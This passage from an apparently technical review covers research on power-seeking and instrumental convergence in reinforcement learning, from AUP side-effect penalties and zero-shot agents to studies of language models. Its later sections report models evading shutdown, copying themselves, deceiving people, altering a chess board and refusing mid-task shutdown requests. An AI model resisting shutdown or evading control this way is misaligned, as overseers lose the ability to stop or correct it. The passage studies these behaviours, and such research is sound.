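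A much simpler method, which penalized any change from the level's starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still but earned less task reward. In append-spawn, where the level changes on its own, it usually earned no task reward. The random auxiliary reward was therefore most useful where penalizing every change was not workable.

The type of auxiliary reward also mattered. One variant skipped the autoencoder and used a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken copy of each image, so the reward was linear in features, with the pixels as the features. In append-spawn, this variant reduced side effects by 48% and earned as much task reward as the autoencoder version. In prune-still-easy it was no better than PPO, and on the other two tasks it also did worse than the autoencoder version.

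Side effects usually increased when the autoencoder compressed each image less, to 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of those numbers. Rewards based on more numbers were harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on poor estimates of the agent's abilities.

Increasing the number of auxiliary rewards to four or eight also made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more had helped in the gridworlds. In this test the autoencoder still produced only one number, so every auxiliary reward was that number or a positive multiple of it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the extra rewards added networks to train but no new goals. This explains why they didn't help, but not why they made the results worse.

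### Correlated abilities and what they leave open

Turner and colleagues suggest that one auxiliary reward was enough because optimal value is strongly correlated across reward functions. Destroying a pattern lowers what the agent could achieve under many rewards, so it probably does so under any particular one.

This is different from correlation between the rewards of different states, because even if every state's reward is independent, losing half the rooms can only reduce the agent's optimal value, whatever its reward function is. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example that someone who dies can no longer do either of two unrelated things. He said he had no formal explanation for the gridworld results when he published them, and that he worked on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* partly to find one.

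The SafeLife experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but do not measure the correlation. Agents with AUP sometimes learned their task faster than those without it, so Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped by guiding learning, as extra rewards for partial progress would. With a large enough penalty, the agent stopped moving, which avoids side effects without requiring any correlation.

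Even a strong correlation would show only that some states are useful for many goals, not that agents trained on those goals seek out such states. AUP agents keep their options because the penalty applies to losing them, and it applies equally to gaining new ones. In the gridworlds, agents never finished the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and incurred a penalty of λ. The designers could switch this behaviour on or off by changing λ, even though it could look like self-preservation.

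Agents trained only on a task reward are closer to the agents the theorems describe, and they trapped crates and disturbed green cells. This is not evidence against the theorems, because the agents had little use for the options they lost. An agent that collects a reward once and then finishes the episode gains nothing from still being able to move a crate.

AUP did not consistently make agents stay in the game longer, either. In append-still, episodes averaged about 780 steps with AUP and 472 with PPO. In append-spawn, episodes with AUP were 67% as long as those with PPO.

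### Preparing one network for many rewards

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, random rewards can serve as the training tasks themselves. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, drew them equally from three sources:

- goal-reaching rewards, which give −1 per step until the agent reaches a randomly chosen state
- random linear functions of the state
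- neural networks with two layers and random weights

Their method first trains an encoder and a decoder. For each random reward function, the encoder compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder uses z to predict the rewards of other states. The researchers then fix the encoder and train a policy that takes the state and z as inputs. For a new reward function, the agent can compute z from the rewards of only 32 states and act without further training.

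The method of Frans and colleagues cannot work for a reward function that gives each state an independent random number, because knowing 32 of those numbers does not help predict the others. They explain that completely random functions lead to representations that cannot be compressed. Their method therefore cannot learn to encode the typical reward function in a table.

The set of all goal-reaching rewards still meets the theorems' conditions. Swapping two states in a goal-reaching reward gives another goal-reaching reward, so the set is closed under permutation. An agent can also represent each of these rewards compactly, by the location of its goal. Random linear functions and random networks are easy to compress because they give similar states similar rewards, and swapping the rewards of two states would usually break that pattern.

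Frans and colleagues compared their agent with two zero-shot methods that rely more heavily on linear structure. All scores are out of 100:

| Environment | Frans and colleagues | Forward-backward method | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Simulated walker and cheetah | 51.5 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |

The other methods saw the rewards of 5,120 states, while the new agent saw only 32. The forward-backward method scored higher than the new agent when the reward depended on the walker's or cheetah's speed. In the maze, the new agent had its lowest score, 21.3, when a noise generator assigned rewards to locations. Training on all three kinds of random reward gave a higher total score than training on any one or two of them with the same training budget.

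Much of the later work represents a new reward by a linear regression on features. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design in which one network learns the features and another learns a policy for each reward that is linear in them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies from the forward-backward method performed about 80% as well on unseen tasks as leading algorithms trained on each task separately. So networks can learn good policies for many structured rewards at once, at least on standard robot simulations.

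A good average score can hide errors about individual states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that regression minimises the error over all states, so its estimates of the highest rewards can be inaccurate and lead the agent to choose a worse policy. Suppose Off has a reward of 10, and nine other states with the same features have a reward of 0. The regression predicts 1 for all ten. If another state has a reward of 2 and features that no other state shares, the agent goes there instead of shutting down, although Off has five times the reward.

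### Whether the policies share behaviour

A single network produces all of a zero-shot agent's policies, so we might expect them to be similar. Some of this similarity comes from compression, because the agent behaves identically for two rewards with the same z, even if only one of them makes shutdown optimal.

Similar behaviour can result from not telling the agent which reward it has. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary policy-gradient training on a distribution of rewards often produces average behaviour that does not specialise in any of them. Such an agent might avoid shutdown because that is best for the average reward, even if most individual rewards favour shutdown. This would not be the tendency the theorems describe, because they compare agents that each respond to their own reward.

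An agent might behave in some of the same ways under different rewards while it is still finding out which one it has. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, considers an agent that can discover its reward only by visiting states. The agent explores by choosing among the policies it has already learned to reduce its uncertainty about z. Such an agent would have a reason to stay on under almost any reward, because it would learn nothing more after shutting down. It would lose that reason once it knew its reward.

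Frans and colleagues measured task performance, not whether their agents kept options open. If someone added an off switch to their environments, whether switching off was an agent's best choice would depend on whether a constant was added to every step's reward, even though that constant doesn't change the best route to the goal. With a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal, an agent 20 steps away would do better to switch off, if switching off stopped the penalties. If 1 were added to every step's reward, switching off would never be better than going to the goal.

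### Studies that measure option-keeping directly

To test the counting claim, researchers would train separate networks on a set of rewards and on permutations of those rewards, or of their feature weights. Every agent would need to try the off switch during training, so that the switch's reward could affect what it learned. The researchers would then count how many agents avoided the switch. No published study appears to have done this. *The Veto Variable*, in its August 2026 review of formal work on power-seeking, lists theorems and measurements of POWER in gridworlds. POWER is an average of optimal values, so measuring it shows which states are useful but not what a network would learn from any one reward.

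The training procedure in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) comes close to part of this design. For each training run of agents that cook and deliver soup, the researchers drew a random weight for each of several events, such as picking up a plate or putting an onion in the pot, and added the resulting rewards to the task reward. They did this to make the agents behave differently, whereas a test of the theorems would look for what the agents had in common. Every run also rewarded the agents for the same task, so any shared behaviour might come from that task instead of from a general tendency.

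Other researchers reward agents for keeping options open. Their reward is empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. In a gridworld without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a set number of steps. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) trains agents to maximise empowerment, then trains them further on goals throughout the grid. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents gathered resources and tools in Crafter, a survival game, and learned to dodge and kill enemies.

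These experiments show that networks can learn to gain power, and what they do to gain it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, including that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, an agent's empowerment sets a lower bound on its average reward across goals. But the counting claim predicts that agents will learn to keep options open when they are rewarded for something else, and an experiment that rewards keeping options open cannot test that.

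*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the theoretical concern in terms of reward averaged over all possible reward functions, but notes that experiments on language models often measure whether a model evades human control, such as by altering the board in a game of chess or sabotaging a shutdown command.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, measured how such behaviour changes during training. They gave 76 prompts to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model, saved at different points in its training. The prompts test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted the responses that scored at least 0.5:

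| Point in training | Share of responses counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, in areas such as mathematics and coding. Between the first and last rows of the table, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental responses and three started producing them. The rate of instrumental responses also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak.

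The study is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. It does not test the counting claim, because it compares stages of one model's training instead of models trained on permuted rewards. It also uses prompts to measure what the model writes about a situation, which may differ from what the model would do as an agent.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents' actions more directly. It inserts a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observes how the agent responds. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as wanting to finish the task or doubting that the request was authorised. The first reason resembles instrumental convergence, since an agent that has shut down cannot finish the task.

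The method can cover many tasks, and one could treat an agent's instructions as the parameters in the retargetability theorem. But the tasks come from benchmarks and real use, where people want the agent to get something done. Counting over an orbit would also require the permuted tasks, including those that ask the agent to shut down.
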